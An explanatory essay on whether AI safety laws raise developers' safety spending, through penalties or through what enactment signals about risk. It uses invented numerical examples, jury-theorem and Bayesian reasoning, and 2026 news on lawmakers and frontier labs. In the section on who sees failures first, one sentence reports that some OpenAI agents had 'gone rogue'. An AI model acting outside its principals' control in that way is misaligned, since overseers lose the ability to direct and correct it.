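# What AI safety rules tell developers about risk, and whether that changes their safety investment

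## How a safety rule can change what a developer spends

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence systems do. Many apply to developers, the companies that train AI models, and some single out frontier developers, which train the most capable ones. Companies that only use AI (adopters) often have separate duties. If a rule for developers works, it does so mostly by raising their safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power they use, and the delay they accept, to reduce the harm their models may do. Delay counts as investment because a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

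A safety rule can lead a developer to spend more on safety in two ways. The developer's managers will consider what a breach would cost, which depends on the fine, and may raise the safety budget to avoid a breach. They may also ask whether lawmakers think the danger is greater than the company does and, if so, whether the company has been too relaxed about it. That concern can also lead them to spend more, regardless of the fine.

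A developer that breaches a safety rule faces an expected penalty, which is the size of the legal sanction multiplied by the probability of receiving it. The rule's deterrence effect is the change in safety investment that this expected penalty causes. Economists who study law have mostly worked on this effect. However, in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, Rasmusen (2017) doubts that penalties are the typical motive for compliance.

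An expressive effect is any change in behaviour that comes from what a rule communicates, as distinct from its penalties. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives the example of a one-way traffic sign. A driver who knows that other drivers have seen the sign will follow it to avoid a head-on collision, even if no police are present. The informational effect is the kind of expressive effect in which a rule changes beliefs about how large a risk is. McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law*, illustrates it with anti-smoking laws, from which a smoker may infer that lawmakers take the health risk seriously. Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, developed a theory of why people should believe lawmakers. The first question here is how a changed belief would affect a developer's budget.

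### A model of the spending decision

Suppose a developer chooses its safety spending s, in millions of dollars, to make this total as small as possible:

s + θ(D + F)/(1 + s)

Here θ is the developer's estimate of the probability that its model will cause a serious harm without any safety work. D is the developer's own loss if the harm happens, such as lost customers and the cost of repairs. F is the expected penalty once harm has happened, so a $3 billion fine that a regulator imposes half the time counts as $1.5 billion. Dividing by 1 + s gives safety spending diminishing returns. The first million dollars halves the risk, but cutting it to a tenth takes nine million in total.

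The set-up comes from the standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell (2008) describes in *liability for accidents*. In that model, a party weighs its spending on care against the probability of an accident times the harm. The formula given earlier is a special case of one that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed in 2002 for computer security. In their formula, a firm's chance of a breach falls with its security spending z as v/(αz + 1)^β, where v is the chance before any spending and α and β describe how well the spending works. Setting α and β to 1 gives the earlier formula. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson) sets out the general function. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a similar function to companies that supply and use language models, but it covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic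 risks.

To find the best choice, compare the cost of one more unit of spending, which is 1, with the expected loss it removes, which is θ(D + F)/(1 + s)². The developer should stop where the two are equal:

s = √(θ(D + F)) − 1

If θ(D + F) is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it saves and the developer spends nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates the risk at 1% and its own loss at $10 billion (D = 10,000, in millions of dollars). With no penalty, it spends √100 − 1 = 9, or $9 million. A legislature then passes a rule, which could take one of three forms. The first carries no fine but raises the developer's risk estimate to 2%. The second leaves the estimate at 1% but adds an expected penalty of $1.5 billion. The third raises the estimate to 2% and adds the same penalty.

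| What the rule does | θ | F ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Chance of harm left, on the developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the rule) | 1% | 0 | 9.0 | 0.10% |
| Changes the belief only | 2% | 0 | 13.1 | 0.14% |
| Adds the penalty only | 1% | 1,500 | 9.7 | 0.09% |
| Does both | 2% | 1,500 | 14.2 | 0.13% |

The belief alone adds about 4.1 and the penalty alone about 0.7, which sum to 4.9 before rounding. Together they add 5.2. The extra 0.3 arises because the penalty is imposed after harm occurs, so it has a larger effect on a developer that thinks harm is more likely. The same $1.5 billion penalty adds 0.7 to spending at a risk of 1% and 1.0 at a risk of 2%. There is therefore no single way to divide the total between deterrence and information, because the penalty accounts for 0.7 if it is counted first and 1.0 if it is counted second.

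Information has a larger effect than the fine in the table because the example doubles the developer's estimate but uses a fairly modest penalty, so the table doesn't show that information works better than fines in general. An expected penalty of $10 billion would have had exactly the same effect as the doubling, and a rule that raised the developer's estimate from 1% to only 1.15% would have had no more effect than the $1.5 billion penalty. The model doesn't predict how much an actual rule would change a developer's estimate, so that has to be measured.

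The dollar amounts are even less reliable than the comparison. Under this curve, a developer never spends more than a quarter of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found a ceiling of about 37% for the functions they studied. Willemson then built other functions that satisfy their assumptions and raise the ceiling towards 50%, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. He adds that there is no reason to think either of the original functions matches a real case. The formula is useful for showing the direction of the effects and how they affect each other.

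A changed belief can also lower spending. If the developer had put the risk at 1% and took a mild rule as a sign that lawmakers saw little danger, it might lower its estimate to 0.5%. Its spending would then fall from 9 to 6.6, even with the $1.5 billion penalty in force.

A rule can also change beliefs about things other than risk. According to Rasmusen, McAdams distinguishes information about physical facts, about other people's opinions and about how strictly the state enforces its law. Only the physical facts belong to θ in the formula. News of strict enforcement raises F, so it works through deterrence. News of public disapproval would raise D if that disapproval drove customers away from the developer.

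### Harm to outsiders

D covers only the developer's own losses. The harm an AI model does may fall largely on people who have no dealings with its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and concludes that companies may not have enough incentive to invest in reducing such harms.

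Information about risk has a limited effect when a developer counts only its own losses. If the event that would cost the invented developer $10 billion would also cost outsiders $30 billion, someone who counted all the harm would spend $19 million on safety at a risk of 1% and $27.3 million at 2%. The developer would spend $9 million and $13.1 million. Learning that the true risk is 2% rather than 1% therefore raises the developer's spending, but it also widens the gap from $10 million to $14.2 million.

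A starker case is a developer that would lose only $50 million itself. If it estimates the risk at 1%, its expected loss is $500,000 and it spends nothing on safety. If it doubles its estimate to 2%, it still spends nothing. With the $1.5 billion expected penalty added, the same change of belief raises its spending from $2.9 million to $4.6 million. When a developer has little of its own at stake, information about risk changes its spending only if there is also a penalty.

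A developer also has more at stake if its managers care about outsiders. If they give a dollar of harm to outsiders a tenth of the weight of a dollar of their own losses, the developer with the $10 billion loss spends 10.4 at a risk of 1% and 15.1 at 2%. Customers can also give a developer a financial reason to reduce risk, though this does little to protect strangers. Shavell notes that buyers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one. In Tsoy's model, a provider that never pays for accidents directly still invests in safety because the companies using its model will pay higher fees for a safer one. It may still invest too little, since the fees return only part of what its customers gain.

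In principle, liability covers harm to outsiders. If the developer had to compensate them in full, F would be 30,000 and its choice would match that of someone who counted all the harm. Shavell shows that when only a fraction q of injurers have to pay, damages must rise to the harm divided by q to keep the incentive intact. He also describes the judgment-proof problem, in which a company cannot pay out more than it owns. This limits D + F for a developer whose model could do harm far beyond its assets. Once an accident would already bankrupt the company, a larger fine gives it no further reason for care, but a higher estimate of the risk still does, because it means a greater chance of losing the company.

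### Risks that spending cannot reduce

A developer may accept that a risk is large, stand to lose a great deal from it, and still spend nothing on safety because the available work would reduce the expected loss by less than it costs. This would happen in the earlier example of a $10 billion loss with no penalty if safety work were far less productive, so that the risk fell as θ/(1 + 0.005s). When the developer estimates θ at 1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the first million dollars of spending would reduce it by only about half a million, so the developer spends nothing. If a rule raises that estimate to 2%, the first million would still reduce the expected loss by just under a million, so the developer continues to spend nothing.

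Learning that a risk is higher can even lead a developer to spend less on safety. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), an exposition of Gordon and Loeb's model, observes that a firm may do better to spend more on protecting moderately vulnerable data than highly vulnerable data. Take Gordon and Loeb's other function, v^(αz + 1), with an invented loss of $1 billion and α set at 0.1. A firm that puts the chance of a breach at 50% should spend about $51 million, while one that puts it at 99% should spend nothing, because spending barely lowers a chance that high.

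AI developers probably seldom face a risk they can do nothing to reduce, since they can usually delay a model or decline to release it, and both count as safety investment. But delay helps little if a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous. What developers learn from a rule about whether a risk can be reduced may therefore matter as much as what they learn about its size.

### Penalties for missed procedures

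The formula includes only penalties imposed after harm, but many AI rules penalise a developer for skipping a procedure, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, mandates risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). A developer facing an expected penalty of $3 million for omitting an assessment that costs $2 million will carry out the assessment whether it thinks the risk of harm is 1% or 2%. The expected penalty doesn't depend on the developer's estimate of that risk, and the assessment may or may not make the model safer.

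A rule can also tie the penalty to a standard of care, as negligence law does, so that a developer pays for harm only if it spent too little on safety beforehand. This can make a given penalty much more effective. Suppose the $1.5 billion penalty applies only to developers that spent less than $12 million. At a risk of 1%, the original developer would face a total cost of $19.7 million if it met the standard and $20.4 million if it chose the best amount below it. It therefore spends $12 million, compared with $9.7 million under the unconditional penalty. It would comply with any standard up to about $13.6 million.

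Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model AI rules as minimum safety standards with strict penalties for falling short. They find that a weak standard can reduce safety if it binds only the companies that adapt a general-purpose model for particular uses. The model's developer can then cut its safety work, knowing that those companies must make up the shortfall. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost function and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining among the companies. The result therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has yet checked against real companies.

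In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard below what companies would choose anyway does not change their investment. Likewise, a rule requiring $5 million of safety work has no deterrence effect on the invented developer, which already spends $9 million. But if the developer concludes from the rule's passage that the risk is closer to 2% than 1%, it will raise its spending to $13.1 million.

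## The case that an enacted rule informs developers

People can learn about a risk from a legislature's vote even if no legislator knows more about it than they do. In Dharmapala and McAdams's model of how this works, each legislator has a private signal, meaning a piece of evidence that is more likely to turn up if a claim is true than if it is false. It might be a letter from a constituent or a conversation with an engineer. One signal is weak evidence, but a majority vote combines many. Citizens who see the result can treat it as better evidence than anything they hold themselves and update, meaning they revise their estimate of the risk.

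In *Is there an “informative” function of law?*, Tena-Sánchez and León (2018) set out the conditions the theory needs. The legislators must choose between two options and want the same outcome. Each must have a signal that is right more often than not and vote sincerely based on it. Citizens must also know that the legislature works this way, or they would have no reason to trust its majority over their own judgement.

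Dharmapala and McAdams illustrate the theory with a ban on smoking in public places. Suppose nobody is sure whether smoke harms bystanders, but every legislator has some evidence about it. When a majority votes for the ban, a citizen can infer that most of that evidence pointed to harm, and she raises her estimate of the risk. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, McAdams said that a nonsmoker who now thinks smoke more harmful will go to more trouble to avoid it, and may confront a smoker. Smokers who expect a confrontation are more likely to give in, even if no police officer ever appears. McAdams added that this fails with people who are happy to get into a shouting match.

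The smoker in this example may change his behaviour only because other people's beliefs have changed. Similarly, a developer might respond to customers who are alarmed by a rule.

A law can also reveal how many people are breaking it. If legislators raise the penalty for driving without a child's car seat, parents may conclude that many families are ignoring the rule. Geisinger and Stein (2016) give this example in *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, but think McAdams focuses too narrowly on risk, public attitudes and compliance, since a law can inform people about many other things. A law can, for example, inform developers about whether a safeguard works. A rule that mandates a particular test suggests that lawmakers believed the test reduces the risk, and a developer that had thought the test useless might reconsider.

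### The jury theorem

The theory relies on a result that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, is right more often than any one of them. Its reliability also approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, then

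P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Suppose three legislators are each right 55% of the time. All three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right 57.5% of the time. With nine legislators, the majority is right about 62% of the time, and with 101, about 84%.

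Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious, or odds of 1 to 4. If a rule passes, then by Bayes' theorem the developer should multiply those odds by the chance that the rule would pass if the risk were serious, divided by the chance that it would pass if the risk were minor. With nine legislators, this ratio is 62.1/37.9, or about 1.6, so the developer should raise its estimate to 29%. With 101, the ratio is 84.4/15.6, or about 5.4, and the estimate should rise to 57%. If the 101 legislators voted the rule down, the estimate should fall to about 4%. But many bills never reach a vote, and a developer learns much less from that.

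These figures assume that each legislator is right 55% of the time when the risk is serious and 55% of the time when it is minor. This is a stronger condition than being right 55% of the time overall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. A legislator who supports every safety bill is right about every serious risk and wrong about every minor one, so her vote carries no information about the risk.

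Suppose that, without safety work, a serious risk means a 3% chance of the $10 billion harm from the previous section's spending example, and a minor one means 0.5%. A developer that thinks the risk is 20% likely to be serious then has an overall estimate of 1%, as in that example. The vote of 101 independent legislators raises the estimate to 1.9%, and with no penalty the developer's spending rises from $9 million to $12.9 million. In the earlier example the estimate doubled, which is roughly what the theorem implies for a legislature of this size if its members really were independent and right 55% of the time.

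A developer can usually see the vote count as well as the result. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* includes a Convincing Majorities Theorem on how far a majority vote should count as evidence that the better policy won. In the simple model here, only the margin matters. A 51–50 vote provides no more evidence than one legislator's signal, because the other hundred cancel out, and it should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to 23%. A 60–41 vote should raise it to 92%.

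A unanimous vote is much better evidence that legislators had a common reason for their votes than that they were right. If 101 legislators each had an independent 55% chance of being right, they would almost never all agree. The common reason may or may not have been a good one, so unanimity is not overwhelming proof.

In *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Edelman accepts the mathematics but points out that its legal meaning depends on how "more likely than not to vote correctly" is read. It could mean that each legislator has a separate 55% chance of being right on every bill, as in the calculation above. It could also mean that the members are all right together on 55% of bills and all wrong together on the rest. The majority would then be right 55% of the time, however many people voted, and the developer should move only to 23%. Or it could mean that, on this particular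 bill, about 55% of the members are certain to be right and the others certain to be wrong. A member picked at random would still be right about 55% of the time, but the majority couldn't be wrong, and the developer should move to 100%.

A developer can't tell from one vote which of these descriptions fits. The developer would need a record of how past votes turned out, and legislatures haven't been voting on AI long enough to produce much of one.

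### Legislators who share their sources

Legislators who vote in secret and never discuss a bill can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by common causes, such as evidence, concepts or methods that the voters share. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Party discipline has a similar effect. If 101 legislators belong to nine blocs of roughly equal size, and each bloc follows a leader who is right 55% of the time, the vote combines only nine signals, and the majority is right 62% of the time instead of 84%. Much looser ties would reduce accuracy as much. Statisticians estimate that n correlated observations are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. With 101 votes, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the number to about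 nine.

Shared evidence also limits how accurate a larger legislature can be. Suppose all 101 members rely on the same briefing, which is sound 80% of the time. Each member is right 60% of the time when the briefing is sound and 35% of the time when it is misleading, which still averages 55%. But the majority is right only about 78% of the time, and adding more members could never raise that above 80%, because a misleading briefing tends to make most members wrong at once.

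The table gives the effect of each arrangement on the invented developer, which starts at 20% and faces no penalty.

| How the 101 legislators vote | Chance the majority is right | Developer's belief that the risk is serious | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote yet | – | 20% | 9.0 |
| All follow one leader | 55% | 23% | 9.4 |
| Nine independent blocs | 62% | 29% | 10.1 |
| All rely on one briefing | 78% | 47% | 12.0 |
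| All independent | 84% | 57% | 12.9 |

The briefing example also shows why taking shared evidence into account doesn't easily save the theorem. Once we know whether the briefing was sound, the votes are independent again, but when it was misleading, the legislators are no longer right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the claim that very large groups are infallible, but finds it more plausible that larger groups do better than smaller ones.

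The problem is probably worse for AI than for smoking. Most legislators have seen people smoke, and many will know someone who became ill from it. Few have experience of an AI model causing serious harm, so they are likely to depend on the same witnesses and reports.

### When one legislature copies another

In *The Law of Other States* (2006), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein applied the jury theorem to whole legislatures. They argued that if many states have adopted a law, another state has some reason to think the law is good, provided that the states face similar problems and made their decisions independently. A developer could reason the same way. If the 101-member legislature's rule has brought the developer's estimate to 57%, the same rule from a second legislature that is equally accurate and entirely independent should raise it to about 88%. If the second legislature copied the first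 one's bill, the estimate should stay at 57%.

Later laws can add no information about a risk even when every legislature investigates it and acts sensibly. Suppose several equally accurate legislatures start out thinking the risk is as likely to be serious as not, and each follows its own findings when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two find danger and pass a rule. The third finds little danger but passes the rule too, because it can see that the first two found the opposite. It would have passed the rule whatever it found, so its vote reveals nothing about its own investigation. The same is true of every legislature after it. A developer that counts ten similar laws as ten separate judgements may therefore have only two.

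A legislature that holds its own hearings and then changes the bill it started with gives better evidence that it examined the issue independently. A developer operating in several places would therefore learn more from how the rules differ than from how many there are.

### Legislators with other aims

Dharmapala and McAdams begin with sincere voting, then consider strategic voting, lobbying, legislators who want to take a public position, and the effect of legislative institutions. All of these can change how much a developer should infer from the result of a vote.

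A strategic legislator considers when her vote would make a difference. *Political Economy Lecture 3* (Acemoglu, 2017) compares this to an auction in which the item has the same value for everyone, so bidders have to consider what they could infer from winning. In a simple majority vote of 101 legislators, one vote matters only if the other hundred are evenly split. Their signals about the danger then cancel out, and the legislator can reasonably follow her own. If the rule needed 68 votes, hers would matter only if exactly 67 others supported it. If those 67 were voting on their own signals, their support would be such strong evidence of danger that she should vote yes even if her own signal pointed the other way. But if everyone reasons like this, a yes vote no longer reveals the legislator's own signal. A developer that treated 68 yes votes as 68 separate signals of danger would therefore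 overestimate the danger.

Even sincere legislators reveal their signals only if the signals can change their votes. Suppose that they too start at 20%. A signal that is right 55% of the time moves a legislator up to 23% or down to 17%. A legislator who supports the rule only if the chance of serious risk is above 50% will vote no either way, and one who thinks a 10% chance is enough will vote yes either way. The signal affects the vote only if the legislator's threshold lies between 17% and 23%. Weak signals may therefore have no effect on the vote, although these are the signals that the theorem is supposed to make useful.

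Some legislators care more about how a vote will look to their supporters than about whether the rule is justified. If they balance each other, passage is only somewhat less informative. Suppose 35 of the 101 support every AI safety bill and 35 oppose every one. The other 31 vote on their signals, and their majority is right about 71% of the time, so passage should raise the developer's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious to 38%. But if 45 always vote yes and 25 always vote no, the rule needs only six of the remaining 31 votes. It will pass more than 99% of the time whether the risk is serious or minor, so the developer learns almost nothing from its passage.

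Lobbying can weaken or strengthen the evidence, depending on which side lobbied. Suppose lobbyists in favour of a rule make each of the 101 legislators five percentage points more likely to support it, whether or not the risk is serious. Each legislator then supports it with a probability of 60% if the risk is serious and 50% if it is minor. If the rule passes, the developer's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious should rise from 20% to only 33%. If lobbyists against the rule instead reduce support by five points, those probabilities of support fall to 50% and 40%, and the rule's passage should raise the developer's estimate to about 86%. A developer that campaigned against a rule and lost therefore has more reason to take the result seriously, at least if its campaign affected the vote.

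This assumes that lobbyists push every legislator by the same amount. A lobbyist who chooses what information to give legislators can have more influence. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a large majority election in which voters' private information would otherwise lead to the right result. They show that someone who supplies additional information can bring about any outcome, provided the voters settle on one particular pattern of behaviour among those that are rational for them. The persuader doesn't need detailed knowledge of the voters' private information.

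People will discount a law if they suspect that interest groups shaped it. In Rasmusen's example, the chicken industry wants the government to tell people that cholesterol is unhealthy, while the beef industry wants the opposite. If the public thinks official statements simply reflect which industry won, people will learn nothing from the resulting laws. In *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's book, Gulati therefore predicts that laws about risk will change behaviour more where the state does good research and resists interest groups, both of which researchers can measure.

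### Evidence that comes out during lawmaking

The jury theorem describes people who vote on what they already know, whereas legislators also argue, hear witnesses and read each other's evidence. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking* concludes that the theorem has little if any role in courts whose judges deliberate and expect to set precedents. Deliberation makes legislators' votes less independent, but it may also leave legislators better informed, because they can examine the evidence itself instead of just adding up opinions.

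Tena-Sánchez and León, who tested the theory in an online experiment, doubt that people reason the way the theorem requires. They suggest that a law can change beliefs because expert information comes out while lawmakers are considering it. This effect could be much stronger than that of pooling opinions. One expert review that is right 84% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of 101 independent legislators who are each right 55% of the time.

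If the hearings are public, a developer can judge the testimony for itself, so it can learn as much from a bill that fails as from one that passes. But if the evidence is secret, perhaps because it concerns weapons, the legislators' vote may be the developer's only clue to what the experts told them.

Lawmakers could also publish the evidence without making a rule. Rasmusen observes that if the US Food and Drug Administration allowed every drug onto the market but put a seal of approval on the safe and effective ones, the law would still be largely effective. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why regulators, if they know more than consumers, don't just put a "would have banned" label on a drug instead of banning it. Gulati is not convinced that governments usually communicate risks by making laws, particularly when the need is urgent, because they can publish reports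 from independent research institutes.

Developers may learn more about risk from an enacted rule than from a warning, because a government can easily issue a warning, while a rule has to survive opposition from people who will bear its costs. Lawmakers who accept a political fight show that they believe the evidence. But if the evidence was public for months before the vote, an attentive developer will already have taken it into account. Enactment would then add only what the developer learns from the lawmakers' decision to act on it.

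### Evidence from several companies

The theory applies most plausibly to AI where a public body can see evidence that no single developer has. A developer probably knows far more about its own models than any legislator does. But it may know very little about failed tests and near misses (events in which a safeguard failed but nobody was harmed) at its competitors, which have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose them. A government agency that receives test results and incident reports from all developers can combine that evidence.

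Suppose a developer should expect an average of two near misses a year if a risk is serious and one if it is minor, and that near misses occur independently. A developer that has had two in a year could easily have been unlucky with a minor risk. If it had put the probability that the risk is serious at 20%, it should raise that to only 27%. Now suppose five similar developers have each had two. An agency that receives all their reports knows of ten near misses, when a minor risk would have produced an average of five. Starting from the same 20%, the agency should raise the probability to 63%. If lawmakers then pass a rule because of the agency's findings, each developer can learn from the rule something it could not have worked out from its own records.

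Pooling reports can also show that a risk is smaller than one company feared. If the other four developers had reported no near misses, the total would be two, when even a minor risk would have produced five on average. The probability that the risk is serious should then fall below 1%. A decision not to regulate could inform developers in this case, as long as they knew the agency had looked at the reports and found little in them.

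Pooled reports, like pooled votes, may not be independent. If the five companies train their models in similar ways and use the same safety tests, ten near misses may have a single cause. They would then be weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones, although they could alert all five companies to a shared weakness. Selective reporting would also distort the total, especially if the companies disagreed about what counts as a near miss.

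The argument from pooled evidence is also weaker for the first AI rules than for later ones, because public bodies often receive incident reports only when a rule requires companies to submit them. The legislators who pass the first reporting rule can't have seen the pooled evidence unless developers have already shared their results voluntarily or a government institute has tested several companies' models. Developers can learn from that rule's passage only what legislators knew beforehand. Later, they can learn what the reports show through published summaries, official warnings or amendments to the rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether pooled evidence has yet changed a developer's estimate of any risk.

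## The case that developers learn little from a rule

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, a sceptic about the informational effect, thinks that law changes conduct mainly through coercion, according to Rasmusen's review of Schauer's *The Force of Law* and McAdams's book. Schauer considers what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the puzzled man, who wants to do the right thing and looks to the law to find out what it is, so he needs information but no threats. Schauer accepts that such people may exist but doubts that they matter much in practice. He thinks most of us decide what is right first and then check whether the law will punish us for it.

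Schauer also counts shaming and loss of reputation as coercion. On this view, a developer that spends more on safety because a rule has alarmed its customers is still responding to coercion. The informational effect then covers only cases where a rule changes the developer's own mind.

The puzzled man wants moral guidance, though, whereas a developer needs to know how likely a harm is. A manager who would never ask a legislature what is right might still accept its evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. But Rasmusen's example of drug approval gives sceptics some support even on questions of fact. He thinks the law mainly informs the buyers of drugs, while the sellers obey it mainly because they are coerced. A drug company already knows the results of its own trials, and an AI developer is in much the same position.

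Rasmusen also says that people should move towards other people's beliefs unless they understand why those people went wrong, and that most people start with weak opinions on political questions. Neither point applies much to frontier developers, who have studied AI risk for years and can easily think of reasons why legislators might misjudge it. Some already think the danger is large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

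A developer that is already worried about a risk can learn little from a rule. In the previous section's example, the vote of 101 independent legislators raised a developer's belief that a risk was serious from 20% to 57%, and its spending by $3.9 million. The same vote would raise the belief of a developer that started at 90% to 98%, and its spending by only $0.6 million, from $15.6 million to $16.2 million.

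### Who sees the failures first

Developers run their models every day and see most failures before anyone in government does. In a letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. These groups want mandatory independent audits, so they have a reason to stress the problem. But events the same month suggest they were largely right about where lawmakers get their information.

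In early September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Straits Times) reports that lawmakers from both parties responded by calling for new rules. Some of OpenAI's AI agents had recently gone rogue, and in the same week the company asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

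Developers also help write the rules. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had confirmed it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. OpenAI has mostly supported bills written by others. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that one of its executives endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, described the company's position as "Whatever we can get through" and also backed a House framework and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks.

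A developer can endorse a bill without having supplied the evidence behind it. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for a California law on AI auditors around the time the governor's office said the governor had signed it, too late to influence the legislators.

Developers may have more influence through the tests they design. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies' safety evaluations make the industry the technical authority on which regulators rely, though they don't claim that the evaluations are useless. They quote Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety bill, in which the company argued that the science of evaluation was too young for prescriptive legislation. If legislators depend on developers for both the test results and the standards for judging them, a developer will learn little from the resulting rule.

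### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule shows why a developer should ignore a rule that rests entirely on its own evidence. Suppose the developer tests a model and it fails. The test is more likely to end in failure if the risk is serious, so the developer raises its estimate. It then sends the result to legislators, who pass a rule. The developer's odds that the risk is serious should now be

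odds after the test × P(rule passes | failed test, serious risk) / P(rule passes | failed test, minor risk)

If the legislators know nothing about the risk except the test result, they are equally likely to pass the rule whether the risk is serious or minor. The fraction then equals 1, so the rule doesn't change the odds that the risk is serious.

Suppose a developer initially puts the probability that a risk is serious at 20%. Its model then fails a test that models fail 80% of the time if the risk is serious and 20% of the time if it is minor, which raises the developer's estimate to 50%. Legislators pass a rule 90% of the time after a failure and 10% of the time after a success. A competitor with similar models, which also started at 20% but never saw the test result, should raise its estimate to 42% when the rule passes. The first developer already knew the result, so it should stay at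 50%. If it counted the test a second time by treating the rule as new evidence, its estimate would rise to 74% and its spending would rise from $12.2 million to $14.3 million.

The argument fails if the legislators add evidence of their own. Suppose some of them have other sources, so that after a failed test they would pass the rule 90% of the time if the risk were serious but only 70% of the time if it were minor. If the rule passes, the developer should raise its estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 50% to 56%, and its spending should rise to $12.8 million.

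The argument also depends on the people who set the budget knowing what the company's researchers know. Coxon and Hubinger went public with their concerns, which suggests that strong views among a developer's staff don't always settle what it does. If managers had never heard the staff's evidence, or had dismissed it, they could still learn from it through legislators who took it seriously.

### What a developer can't see from inside

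A developer may know its own model well and still know little about other causes of harm. It can see what users ask for but often can't see what they do with the answers. Police and intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. Fraud that involves several companies' models may show up in national crime figures long before it stands out in any one company's records.

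Developers also have limited knowledge of each other's models. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies can share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to NDTV Profit. The exemption would have little purpose if developers already shared all of this. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need an exemption and had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Developers can learn less from a government that pools their reports if they already share more with each other.

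Outside information would affect only part of a developer's estimate. Half of the original developer's 1% risk might come from faults it understands well and half from attackers it knows little about. If a rule convinced it that the attackers were twice as dangerous as it had thought, its total estimate would rise to 1.5% and its spending from $9 million to $11.2 million, compared with $13.1 million if the whole estimate had doubled.

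The strength of this reply depends on what lawmakers know. If they have little insight into the models, as the advocacy groups wrote in their letter, they would have to rely on what they know about attackers and victims. A frontier developer could therefore learn more from a rule based on a classified briefing about attackers than from one based on a hearing about the developer's own test results.

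### Why a developer may discount a warning

Even if a regulator knows more than a developer, the developer may not believe its warnings. Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, models warnings as cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. A regulator that wants people to use less of a product has a reason to exaggerate the product's faults. People expect this, so they discount the warning.

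In his simplest version, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the regulator knows where. Consumers buy an amount equal to the quality they expect. The regulator would prefer them to buy slightly more or slightly less. In the AI case, quality is how safe a model is, and the developer chooses how widely to release it. A regulator that cares more about harm to outsiders than the developer does will want a narrower release, say by 0.05.

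The regulator can't simply report what it found. If the developer took its reports literally, the regulator would report 0.55 for a model with a safety of 0.60. The developer would learn to add 0.05 back, the regulator would subtract more, and soon the developer could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

The developer can still believe a few broad labels. With a gap of 0.05, the regulator can use at most three labels, covering safety from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87, and above 0.87. A developer that hears the worst label assumes the average for that range, 0.27, and one that hears the middle label assumes 0.70. For a model at 0.53, the regulator wants the developer to act as if safety were 0.48, which is halfway between those averages, so it has no preference between the two labels. It prefers the worst label for a less safe model and the middle label for a slightly safer one, so it has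 no reason to lie about which range the model is in.

The worst label covers more than half of all possible models, so it isn't very alarming. If b is the size of the gap between what the two sides want, the regulator can use n labels only if

2bn(n − 1) ≤ 1

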